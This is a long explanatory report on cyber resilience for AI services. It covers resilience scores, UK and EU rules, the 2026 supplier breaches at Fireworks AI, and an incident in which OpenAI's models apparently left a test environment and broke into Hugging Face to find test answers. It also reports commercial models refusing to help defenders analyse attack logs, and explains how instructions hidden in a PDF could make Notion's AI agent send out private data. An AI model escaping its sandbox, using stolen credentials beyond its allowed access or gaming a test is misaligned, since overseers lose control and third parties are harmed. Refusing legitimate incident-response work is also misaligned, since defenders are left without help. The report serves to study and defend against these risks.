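The measure began in 2003, when Michel Bruneau and colleagues measured how far a community's functions fell below 100% after an earthquake and added up the shortfall until they recovered. *Resilience Assessment of Complex Urban Public Spaces* credits Cimellaro and colleagues with then averaging the remaining functionality over a fixed period. Ganin, Massaro and colleagues (2016), in *Operational resilience*, generalised the idea to networks of many kinds, including software, and let the people with a stake in the system choose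 what to measure. *Piecewise Linear and Stochastic Models for the Analysis of Cyber Resilience* (2023) describes this general method as the usual way to quantify cyber resilience. Strzoda, Grochla and Muñoz-Carpena (2026), in *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment*, use a recent version that divides total actual performance by total normal performance.

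Here is how the score works for three bad days at the retailer.

| What happens in 24 hours | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant shuts down for six hours and nobody replaces it | (18 × 1 + 6 × 0) ÷ 24 | 0.75 |
| The service runs at 60% of capacity for ten hours | (14 × 1 + 10 × 0.6) ÷ 24 | 0.83 |
| The assistant stays up, but 30% of its answers are corrupted: scored on uptime | (24 × 1) ÷ 24 | 1.00 |
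| The same day, scored on correct answers | (24 × 0.7) ÷ 24 | 0.70 |

The ten-hour disruption scores better than the six-hour one because five staff were there to take over. With only two staff, the ten-hour disruption would have scored 0.68, and with none, 0.58.

The corrupted day is either the best or the worst of the three, depending on what the retailer measures. This matters because speed and volume are often the easiest things to measure. *Reliability and Resilience of AI-Driven Critical Network Infrastructure under Cyber-Physical Threats* (2025) scores a network by how much data it carries compared with normal, so carrying forged data at full speed would not lower the score.

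Even 0.70 is too high for the corrupted day, because wrong answers count as zero, the same as no answer. A customer who gets no answer can try again tomorrow or telephone, but one who is wrongly told that a faulty heater can't be returned may throw it away or keep using it.

To include this harm, suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong answer does harm h. The day's average value is then 0.7 − 0.3h. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the average is 0.4. If it does about two and a third times as much harm, the average is zero, and customers would have been equally well off with the assistant switched off all day. Beyond that, the average is negative, which a score between 0 and 1 cannot show.

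The harm also continues after the day ends. The retailer may have to review all 1,200 of the day's answers to find the 360 that were wrong, then contact the customers affected. Ganin and colleagues similarly argue that staff can restart a damaged server fairly quickly, but that checking corrupted data causes serious further delays.

The score also depends heavily on the period measured. The six-hour shutdown scores 0.75 over a day but 0.99 over a 30-day month, so a retailer could make itself look more resilient by choosing the month. Strzoda and colleagues measure only from the start of the disruption to full recovery, and on that basis a total shutdown followed by an instant recovery scores 0.

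A slow decline is also difficult because it has no obvious starting point. Strzoda and colleagues trained software to find the stages of a disruption in simulated wireless networks, then tried it on a simulated airport where queues built up gradually. The software detected the start of the airport disruption late. Its average error in the overall score was below 1% for the networks but nearly 10% for the airport, even with the best model.

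Ligo and colleagues raise the more basic objection that the score doesn't separate the strength of the system from the strength of the attack. A retailer that scores 0.95 after a clumsy attack may be less resilient than one that scores 0.80 after an expert attack. They suggest measuring performance against the attacker's effort instead of against time, but leave the details for later research.

The score is most useful for comparing two designs under the same attack, and much less useful for grading a company. Ganin and colleagues used it to compare simulated networks and found that faster recovery often improved the score more than extra redundancy did.

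### What the law requires now

The online retailer has no legal duty to set an impact tolerance, but a bank with the same kind of assistant might. The UK rules took effect in March 2022, and a transitional period ended in 2025. If the assistant supports an important business service, the bank has to include it when mapping that service and testing whether the bank can stay within tolerance. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, reports that the FCA does not plan to make AI-specific rules and expects firms to manage AI under the existing ones.

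On 15 May 2026, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury published a joint statement on the most advanced AI models and cyber resilience. They judged that these models can already carry out cyber attacks better than a skilled human, as well as faster, more cheaply and on a larger scale. They told firms to ensure that boards understand the risk, fix weaknesses more quickly, manage risks from suppliers and open-source software, and be able to recover quickly. The FCA notes that the statement is not meant to add new expectations. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *United Kingdom FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) still treats it as a clear signal of how the regulator will interpret its rules. The statement is mostly about attackers who use AI, and has little on what a bank should do when its own AI fails.

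UK law also lets the Treasury designate a supplier that many financial firms share as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability. Regulators then directly supervise the services it provides to the financial sector. Shelby notes that commentators expect large AI and cloud companies to be among those designated.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Firms must manage the risks of their information technology, report serious incidents, test their systems and control their dependence on suppliers. Shelby argues that all these duties extend to an AI system supporting a financial service, because it counts as information technology under DORA.

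The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose to people, in finance and other industries. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Providers must protect these systems against outsiders who try to change their behaviour, including by tampering with training data, and can use backup plans to help make them robust. A model that decides whether individuals get credit would normally count as high-risk, but an ordinary support assistant would not.

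These duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to move the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The change still needed formal adoption when Shelby wrote in July. Shelby advises financial firms not to wait for the AI Act, because their operational resilience duties already apply.

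Despite its name, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act governs products rather than the continuity of services. Manufacturers of hardware and software sold in the EU must design their products securely and fix weaknesses during a support period. Since September 2026, they have also had to report weaknesses that attackers are actively exploiting, and most of the other duties begin in December 2027. A company that built an assistant into a smart speaker would have duties under the Act, including for the remote processing the speaker needs to work, but a retailer that only offers an assistant on its website generally would not.

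### When continuity rewards a compromised system

Suppose the retailer discovers that an intruder controls one of the assistant's workers and is reading the conversations of 20 customers an hour. Cleaning the system would mean closing the assistant for 12 hours, but the retailer's tolerance is eight. A manager who is judged on meeting that tolerance has a reason to leave the assistant running. Over 24 hours, leaving it on would score 1.0 for uptime, while closing it would score 0.5. Neither the tolerance nor the uptime score would account for the 240 more customers whose conversations the intruder would read if the assistant stayed on for those 12 hours.

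This is a serious objection to any version of the approach that measures only continuity. Designers who assume a breach can measure the intruder's progress instead. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a study of AI agents that defend networks, uses a score that falls as an attacker stays longer or gets deeper into the system, with up to 20% deducted for disruption the defenders cause. A defender who left the intruder alone to protect uptime would score badly.

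People who put the service first can reply that the tolerance should cover more than availability, because customers also depend on the assistant to give correct answers and keep their conversations private. Ligo and colleagues likewise count confidentiality, integrity and availability among a system's functions. The UK rules allow a tolerance to include measures other than time, and the FCA lists loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of data among the things to consider when setting one. But the FCA's list is guidance, and it does not clearly require a bank to set a separate limit for leaks.

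The retailer could adopt three limits: eight hours without answers, 2% wrong answers about its policies, and 100 customers' conversations exposed. If it leaves the assistant running, it will break the third limit after five hours. Closing the assistant for 12 hours would break the first limit, unless staff can answer enough of the questions. A working fallback therefore also improves security, because it lets the retailer disconnect a compromised system with less disruption to customers.

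Merging these limits into one number would be a mistake. *An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (Ellis, Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes tests of simulated attacks on a military vehicle and proposes a formula for missions with several objectives. The formula squares the score for each objective, averages the squares and takes the square root. If the retailer scored 1.0 for both uptime and correctness but 0 for confidentiality, because an intruder had copied every conversation, the equally weighted result would be 0.82. That is almost the same as the score for a day with ten hours at 60% capacity, but most customers would not regard the two days as similar.

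An average over time is also the wrong measure for a leak, because the loss is permanent. The retailer should instead count the customers affected and never reset the count. But it can only count the exposures it knows about, so if nobody has noticed the intruder, it will appear to be within all three limits.

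## Whether the boundary around an AI service can hold

People who put the boundary first want access controls, such as logins and permissions, to be the main defence. People who design for a breach, or who put the service first, also want these controls but doubt that they keep intruders out reliably enough for that role. The breaches of late 2026 suggest that the controls are not reliable enough when a company shares data or keys with its suppliers. They may work better for a few closely guarded assets such as model weights, but there have been few public tests of this.

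### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI runs and trains openly published models for more than 10,000 businesses. It holds data for many of them and keys to some of their systems, so an intruder who gets past its access controls may not need to breach the customers' own.

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* reports that the credentials belonged to an employee. The intruder had accessed environment variables, the settings in which programs often keep passwords and keys, for evaluation jobs in some customers' accounts. Fireworks first reported no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes a later update in which Fireworks said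 the intruder had also accessed account and billing information and, for a limited set of accounts, "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models".

An intruder reached some customers' model weights through the company that hosted them. The models included "incomplete model weights", according to ITPro's *Thousands of driver's licenses exposed in Uber data breach*. An incomplete model may be useless to a thief, but losing weights is the main example people give when they argue for strong boundaries.

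The second breach began on 23 October with an attack on a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines, according to Greig (2026) in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. The next day the intruder reached the machines through that provider and ran a program there, which exposed more customer data. Fireworks says it detected and fixed this the same day, but the intruder still got invoices, payment histories and datasets. *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (Claims Journal, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who put the number of files in the tens of thousands.

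Fireworks has since replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges and made it harder to create new credentials without permission. These are sensible access controls, but Fireworks cannot impose them on its cloud provider's systems.

### Uber, Notion and Cursor

Uber had taken several precautions that security engineers recommend. It gave its supplier a separate cloud store, put its own security team in charge of the store and turned on alerts. On 7 October, the intruder used the supplier's credentials to copy images of driver's licences from the store, along with drivers' names, addresses and dates of birth. Uber told Iowa's attorney general that no alert went off because the intruder used valid credentials and data flows that the breach at the supplier had opened.

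The separation worked, since the credentials gave no access to Uber's other systems, but the store still held many drivers' licences. ITPro counted at least 16,236 affected drivers from notices in several states, and Inc. Russia puts the number Uber is notifying at nearly 150,000. A stricter login for Uber's own staff would have made no difference, but if the supplier needed each image only briefly, Uber could have reduced the loss by deleting images sooner.

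The dates are also awkward for Fireworks, because the copying took place a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse, and Uber heard about it two days later.

Notion, which makes workplace note-taking software, used Fireworks to run some models and to sort conversations for Insights, a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI. Fireworks told Notion about the second breach on 2 November. At first the breach seemed to involve only synthetic test data, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack*. Four days later Fireworks warned that the intruder might have real customer records, which turned out to be chat transcripts from less than 1% of Notion's workspaces.

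Most of the transcripts had no author's name or workspace identifier, which made them less useful to a thief, but they contained whatever people had typed, including any passwords. Nobody had broken into Notion's own systems.

The damage spread furthest at Cursor, a coding-tool company owned by SpaceX. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* traces the damage to a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks. It is unclear which breach exposed the key. The key gave read-only access to a store of coding-session records, mostly from 2025.

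Some of the records contained other credentials in plain text. The intruder used these to get into business tools that Cursor rents, which held archived code, support data and more credentials. One stolen credential let the intruder publish on Cursor's marketplace for extensions (add-on programs). On 29 October, the intruder posted an altered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension, which stayed up for about 11 hours and reached up to 5,000 users. It tried to give the intruder permanent access to their computers. Cursor said a key step would have failed on most machines because it needed administrator rights, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*.

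In Cursor's case, a read-only key led to altered software on other people's computers, because the material it could read included keys with greater powers. Read-only keys are normally the safe choice, so the case is a good argument against judging a key by its formal permissions. TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* reports Cursor's estimate that the exposed credentials belonged to fewer than 0.01% of its customers, so a very small amount of carelessness was enough.

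| Customer | Boundary it did not control | What limited the harm | What it did afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Fireworks' protection of the store's credentials | A store separate from Uber's other systems | Cut its data connections with Fireworks and investigated |
| Notion | The cloud provider's defences, then Fireworks' | Few names or identifiers in the transcripts | Disconnected Fireworks, deleted its files there, suspended Insights and told customers to change exposed passwords |
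| Cursor | Fireworks' protection of Cursor's key | Production systems and customers' code were out of reach | Cancelled keys, rebuilt the marketplace and moved its model traffic elsewhere |

Notion's and Cursor's users were further along the chain. Someone who pasted a password into a Notion chat was relying on Notion, Fireworks and a cloud provider they had probably never heard of. The online retailer's customers are in a similar position. If ten suppliers each had an independent 2% chance of leaking the retailer's data in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18%, even if the retailer's own access controls never failed.

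The Fireworks breaches were part of a wider run of attacks on companies that hold other companies' keys. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that Wiz counted security incidents at 14 or more platforms for AI developers between the start of October and early November. One of them, Northflank, told customers to assume that all their environment variables had been exposed to intruders. Another, Zeabur, announced it would close because of its breach. Wiz found no flaw common to all the platforms and too little evidence to attribute the attacks to one group.

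### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

Another intrusion that October also depended on suppliers. Cathedral, a security startup a few months old, was taking part in a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Its researchers tried for several days to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. They then used AI agents to target the ordinary business software that Anthropic uses for sales and administration, and within 12 hours the agents had found a way in.

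They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, including discussions of Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, human-resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

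Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the incident was and whether Cathedral behaved properly. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Anthropic said its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off the access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done, and of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with normal industry practice.

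Cathedral and Anthropic both have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells cyber security, and Inc. Russia reports that three federal agencies recently gave it contracts. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public. The most useful opinion probably comes from Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post. He thought Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better, but he also called connecting outside software a huge problem for every company.

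Anthropic disconnected the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had fixed the flaws. It says it has no sign that anyone else exploited the flaws.

### Whether untouched weights count as a success

Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company lost salary data and chat messages but kept the things it guards most closely. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) describes each AI laboratory as two companies, one that builds models under tight security and one that pays wages and sells licences with the same tools as any ordinary business. On this view, a breach of the second company is embarrassing but tolerable, and the boundary around the first held.

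This is partly right. An intruder who got into sales software did not get the weights, and inner boundaries are meant to prevent that kind of spread. Anthropic's separation also seems to have protected customers' conversations, which many customers would care about more than the weights.

But the result is weak evidence about the inner boundary unless somebody seriously tried to cross it. Cathedral said it kept its access to a minimum. If its agents stopped once they had proved their point, the controls around the weights were not tested. Twelve hours of agents looking for a way in is also a much weaker test than an attack by a patient state, which would have continued, perhaps for months, and could have used the Slack messages to learn who had access to what.

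The messages may also be sensitive in themselves, because discussions of advanced models could reveal valuable research techniques. A laboratory that counts only weights and code as important secrets could wrongly conclude that its security had worked after an intruder read messages worth a great deal to a competitor.

Source code at OpenAI was less well protected. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026) describe how they reached the company's internal code on 25 July. All three work at Hacktron AI, which sells AI tools for finding security flaws. They uploaded a specially made image to OpenAI's public developer forum. The forum's software opened the image with an outdated program, which gave them control of the forum's server. A flaw in OpenAI's shared login system then let them take over employees' ChatGPT accounts, some of which were connected to the company's code.

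Hackers who breached OpenAI proved it by submitting a harmless proposal for a code change, and say they did not study or download any of the code. OpenAI fixed the flaws within 14 hours of the report and paid the hackers $6,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools*.

Three people with less than $3,000 to spend on AI got from OpenAI's public forum to its code in under 72 hours. OpenAI presumably did not think of the forum as a way into its code. But the two shared a company login, so the boundary between them depended on the security of that login.

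The researchers first tried to write the attack with Claude Opus 4.8 and failed. They succeeded with a version of Claude Opus 5 that has fewer restrictions for authorised security work. This is a serious problem for anyone who relies mainly on a boundary, because the boundary can become inadequate without changing. If a better model comes out in July, a test passed in June may be weak evidence that the boundary still holds.

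### What the counts can show

Reporters choose individual cases partly because they are vivid. Security companies have published figures based on broader data, but nearly all of these companies sell protection against the threats they count.

Pillar Security, which sells security for AI systems, set up decoy AI servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Attempts began within hours of a server appearing in search engines that list machines on the internet. By the end of January, 60% of the traffic was aimed at finding servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to files, databases and other tools. These figures show that somebody will find an unprotected server quickly, but not how well a protected one holds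 up, because the decoys were there to attract attackers.

CrowdStrike, which sells software and services for detecting intruders, analysed activity it observed from July 2025 to June 2026. Business Standard's *LLMJacking* reports that attempts to gain access to models made up 16% of the AI-related attack techniques CrowdStrike recorded, as classified by MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. This is a share of techniques, not of companies, so it would stay the same if attackers used every technique twice as often.

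In one of CrowdStrike's cases, from May 2026, an intruder with a stolen cloud key tried to use a company's AI models. The access controls blocked the attempt as designed, but the same account could obtain the permissions it lacked. The intruder obtained temporary credentials, raised the account's permissions and completed the remaining requirements for access through the administrators' console. Nearly 200,000 requests followed in two minutes before a rate limit slowed them down.

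Counts of leaked keys measure exposure. For example, researchers who searched only the public internet found 2,863 Google keys that also gave access to Gemini. That count leaves out keys in private code, stolen laptops and suppliers' databases, and it does not show how many of the 2,863 keys thieves had used.

Surveys reach more organisations, but their results depend on what respondents know and how they understand the question. Kaspersky, which sells security software, found that nearly one in three organisations had suffered a supply chain incident in the past year, according to Business Standard's *Hackers target AI supply chains as stolen tokens fuel new cyber threat*. That figure covers supply chains of every kind, so it cannot show how often AI suppliers fail, and an "incident" could be minor or severe. Kaspersky separately detected 19,484 malicious open-source packages in 2025, 37%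 more than in 2024, though better detection could explain some of the increase.

### Why breaches do not give a failure rate

Known breaches aren't enough to calculate how often boundaries fail. That also requires the number of attacks that boundaries repelled, which companies rarely publish. Wiz's count is therefore consistent with very different failure rates. Suppose attackers seriously tried to get into 20 platforms for AI developers in October 2026 and succeeded at 14. The failure rate would be 70%. If they had tried 1,400 platforms and succeeded at the same 14, it would be 1%.

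Cathedral's failed attempts on Anthropic's own software show how such evidence gets lost. The public knows about those several days of failed attempts only because the later attempt succeeded and the two companies argued about it. If Cathedral had given up, the press would probably not have reported the attempts, and the public would not have learned that Anthropic's boundary had held.

The count of successful intrusions is incomplete too. Some victims never notice an intruder, and others notice but have no duty to report it. The reported size of a breach can also change, as it did at Fireworks. These gaps make boundaries look stronger than they are, while the lack of data on repelled attacks makes them look weaker, and nobody knows which error is larger.

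A failure rate would also need a clear unit. A low rate per attempt can still mean a worrying rate per year, and a company planning its defences needs the yearly rate. Suppose a service faced 972 attempts a day, as Pillar's decoys did together, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of success. If the attempts were independent, the boundary would have about a 30% chance of failing at least once in a year. Real attempts are not independent, because a thousand guesses at a well-made key are hardly more dangerous than one, while a single new flaw may work against every server that has it.

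Better evidence would come from testers who attacked a random sample of companies with permission, recorded every attempt and published the failed ones. Hacktron and Cathedral did not attack such a sample or record every attempt, and both had a commercial reason to publish a success. Their work shows that particular boundaries could fail, but it is little help in estimating how often others do.

### Prompt injection

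There may be no boundary to strengthen against prompt injection, because the attacker's instructions arrive in material the model is allowed to read. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 that developers may never be able to prevent it completely. The agency contrasted it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs a user's text as a command. Programmers can largely prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but a language model has no equally reliable way to separate them.

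OpenAI made a similar admission in the same month, writing that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be fully solved. It keeps training its models to resist the attacks it finds, which is worth doing, but a company that expects new attacks to keep working cannot rely on its model's resistance alone to keep attackers out.

Published tests of filters generally find that they stop many familiar attacks but do worse against people who adapt to them. A commenter on Schneier on Security's *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft* (2025) repeats a rule of thumb from web security that 95% is a failing grade. This holds if an attacker can keep trying, because a filter that stops 95% of attempts, each independent of the others, has a 64% chance of letting at least one through in 20 tries. Complaints to the retailer's assistant are free to send, so an attacker could easily make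 more than 20.

Access controls can still limit what an injected instruction achieves. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, discussed an attack on Notion's AI agent in which asking for a summary of an innocent-looking PDF could expose a team's private data. The agent's search tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so instructions hidden in the PDF could make the agent use the tool to send the data out. Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses, which would block this route even if the model still followed the hidden instructions.

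He also warned that connections to email and other services might open new ways out, and that the people who decide whether to enable them are unlikely to understand the danger. The retailer faces the same decision each time somebody asks for the assistant to do a little more. Once the assistant can email anyone, for example, the retailer is relying on the model to refuse planted instructions.

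## Whether intrusions are noticed and contained in time

When a boundary fails, defenders have to cut off the intruder before the harm is complete. They can reduce the permanent loss in the expected-loss formula only while the intruder is still copying.

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is an unusually good case for studying detection and containment, because both Hugging Face and the company responsible for the intruder published detailed accounts. Hugging Face's software detected the intrusion, but the company apparently took about two days to end it, and by then the intruder had copied what it was looking for.

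### Four and a half days, two and a half of them inside

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI (2026), the intruders in Hugging Face's systems were OpenAI's own models, which had left a test environment and were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face did not know this while it was responding to the intrusion.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline, which runs from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July to 14:14 on Monday 13 July. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of the models' actions from that period. The true total may be higher, because they could retrieve only some of the logs, which were on a machine outside Hugging Face.

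The models spent only about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, according to trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026). Before that, they prepared on other organisations' machines, including one they had taken over as a base. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 3,779 actions on Thursday and 1,135 on Friday, and Hugging Face had little chance of seeing most of them. Saturday was the busiest day, with 7,677.

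The models got in on Saturday through the software that processes datasets uploaded by users. Like the retailer's program for opening customers' photos, it has to read files from strangers. One malicious dataset made the software expose its settings, including credentials, and another let the models run commands. They then used stolen credentials to move between clusters, which are groups of servers that a company manages together. One credential worked on several clusters, and trackr.live reports that it gave the models administrator control of two of them within one second.

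Most of the times below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The times for control of several clusters and for the last action come from Hugging Face's timeline.

| Event | Time (UTC) | Time since the first leak |
|---|---|---|
| The processing software reveals credentials | Saturday 04:38 | 0 |
| The models share those credentials with one another | Saturday 05:04 | 26 minutes |
| The models first run commands on a Hugging Face machine | Saturday 16:07 | 11.5 hours |
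| The models control several clusters | Saturday 22:43 | 18 hours |
| A private file related to the test reaches the models' own environment | Sunday 17:28 | 37 hours |
| The models copy private source code | Monday 00:50 | 44 hours |
| Last recovered action, after Hugging Face cut access | Monday 14:14 | 58 hours |

Containment therefore came too late to protect the test material and the source code. The models already had the private file almost 21 hours before their last recorded action.

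The damage was still small given how much access the intruder had. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the models reached was five datasets of answers to security challenges. They also read an internal operational database and some search records. Hugging Face's network records showed no sign of a large transfer of data out of that database, although Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, cautions that a clean log does not prove that no data was taken.

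Controls that did not depend on anyone noticing the intruder helped contain the intrusion. The main production database accepted connections only from approved addresses, so it rejected two attempts to enter. Another control stopped malicious changes to the scripts that build Hugging Face's software. Designers who assume a breach recommend such controls, and would have objected to a credential that worked on several clusters.

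Luck also limited the damage. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind* cites a Hugging Face co-founder as saying the intruder was browsing security datasets, not looking for anything to sell. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes an employee who noticed that the models sent every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. A criminal with the same access for 58 hours could have deleted or sold a lot, so the modest damage is weak evidence that Hugging Face responded fast enough.

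### Why the response was slow

Hugging Face used AI to detect the intrusion. Its security systems produce many records, most of them harmless, and language models pick out the ones that matter. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), correlating several signals revealed the compromise.

Hugging Face said its system correlated the signals but then failed to mark the alert as critical or page the on-call team, so it lost valuable time. noze reports that the signals were never correlated during the attack, but trackr.live and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East agree with Hugging Face that the failure came afterwards. The difference matters because a company that can't connect the signals needs better detection, while one that connects them but alerts nobody mainly needs better rules for paging staff.

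Tom's Hardware, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. That would put detection on Saturday, possibly before the models controlled several clusters. The dwell time, which is the time between an intruder's entry and discovery, depends on what counts as discovery. It was probably less than a day if measured to when software raised an alert, but may have been much longer if measured to when somebody with the power to act understood the alert.

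The alert would have been hard to judge even on a weekday. A post by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, explains that the models' early probing appeared as many weak signals, each too minor for anyone to escalate. Most of what the models tried failed, and Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face's complaint that thousands of failed attempts hid the successful ones.

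Once staff did act, they shut down the dataset service and cut off the models' internal access. Smaller steps might not have worked, because the models had installed programs on 11 servers, and these programs came back after someone deleted individual copies. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that tearing down whole clusters was often the safest way to contain the attack.

Changing the credentials did not necessarily end access at once either. The models had stolen a signing key that Hugging Face's systems used to make digital passes proving who was sending a request, so the models could make valid passes of their own. trackr.live explains that replacing such a key takes full effect only when every system that checks passes stops trusting the old one, and many systems keep a copy of the trusted keys for hours. If the retailer replaces its signing key at noon, the document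 store updates its copy at 12:10 and the refund tool updates at 18:00, an intruder can keep making passes that the refund tool accepts until 18:00. The retailer should know these update times before an incident, but trackr.live suspects that few companies have written them down.

Hugging Face has since set up serious alerts to page someone within minutes on any day of the week. It also closed the flaws in its dataset processing, blocked the processing software from reaching cloud credentials and replaced shared access with narrower permissions. The alerting change is the cheapest and would probably have shortened this intrusion the most.

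Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, three days after cutting off the models, and advised users to replace their access tokens. It still did not know who was responsible. OpenAI linked its models to the breach on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the models had stored with another service.

### How fast intruders move and how fast people can act

Before AI agents could carry out whole intrusions, dwell time was usually longer than it was at Hugging Face. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* reports a median of 11 days for intrusions the company investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when victims found the intrusion themselves, 26 when an outsider told them, and 5 when the attacker announced it, usually to demand a ransom.

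These figures describe companies that found an intruder and hired Mandiant. An intrusion that nobody has discovered has no recorded dwell time, so the median probably understates how long intruders go unnoticed. A fall in the median can mean either that defenders have improved or that more attackers finish quickly and send a ransom note.

CrowdStrike's breakout time runs from an intruder's first access to the start of lateral movement, which includes any move to a second system. Its 2025 threat report gives an average of 48 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2024, with a fastest time of 51 seconds. The models at Hugging Face were not obviously faster. They took about six and a half hours to get from their first command to control of several clusters, although they could have reached a second system earlier.

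Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an intrusion that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. An attacker entered through a publicly reachable notebook, a tool for running code in a browser. An AI agent apparently handled everything after that, and it reached and copied a database in under an hour. This is one case, reported second-hand by a company that sells security products, so it shows that such speed is possible but not how common it is.

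Now suppose an alert about the retailer's assistant goes off at 3 a.m. on a Saturday, and the response takes as long as this:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| The page wakes an engineer | 5 |
| The engineer gets to a computer and logs in | 15 |
| The engineer works out what the alert means | 45 |
| The engineer finds a manager who may close the assistant | 30 |
| The engineer closes it | 10 |
| Total | 105 |

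This team would have been too late in Sysdig's case but would have had plenty of time at Hugging Face. If an alert had gone out at the first leak, the team could have shut down the dataset service almost ten hours before the models ran their first command. An alert at that first command would still have let the team act nearly five hours before the models controlled several clusters.

The speed of AI attackers only partly explains what happened. The security company Rapid7 is right to warn that many response procedures assume pauses between the stages of an attack, and one step here took a second, which left no time to respond. But the attack also had long gaps in which defenders could have responded if anyone had been awake.

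The search for a manager is the easiest part of the 105 minutes to remove. The SANS Institute post recommends authorising someone in advance to shut down AI agents, and the same arrangement would save the retailer half an hour. AI may be most useful for shortening the 45 minutes the engineer spends reading logs.

### AI in the investigation

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the 17,600 recovered actions, which would take a person 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, at one minute each. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours rather than the usual days.

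Analysing the logs helped with containment as well as with reconstructing what happened. The models had split up, compressed and encoded much of the material they stole, so most of the credentials in it did not appear as readable text. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter as many exposed secrets as decoding the material did. If a company cancels only the credentials it can see, the intruder may be able to return using the rest.

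Hugging Face's comparison of hours with days is its own estimate, and its disclosure gives no error rate for the AI analysis. Errors are a concern because the logs contained thousands of lines of incoherent text, and code left over from the test looked like malicious software. An AI analyst or a tired person could mistake some of this for a real attack. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) nevertheless lists AI-assisted reconstruction among the measures that worked, along with replacing credentials on a large scale.

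### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models. This meant sending them real attack commands, and the providers' safety systems blocked the requests. According to Forlini, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The model's weights are public, so Hugging Face could run it on its own machines.

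Willison, a critic of the refusals, calls the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Zenity's *Refused at the Worst Moment* argues that the safeguards slowed the defenders and had no effect on the attacker. OpenCode had similar trouble when it investigated its own breach in October.

Providers argue that a model usually cannot identify who is asking. A log full of working attack code looks the same whether a victim or a thief submits it, and both might ask how the code works and what it reached. If the model helped anyone who claimed to be responding to an incident, attackers would make that claim. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

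Zenity's point about the attacker is also weaker than it looks, because OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for the test. The intrusion is therefore poor evidence about whether normal safeguards would hinder an attacker who uses a commercial model. However, those safeguards would not hinder an attacker who runs an open-weight model without restrictions, and Hugging Face's investigators showed that a capable open-weight model was available.

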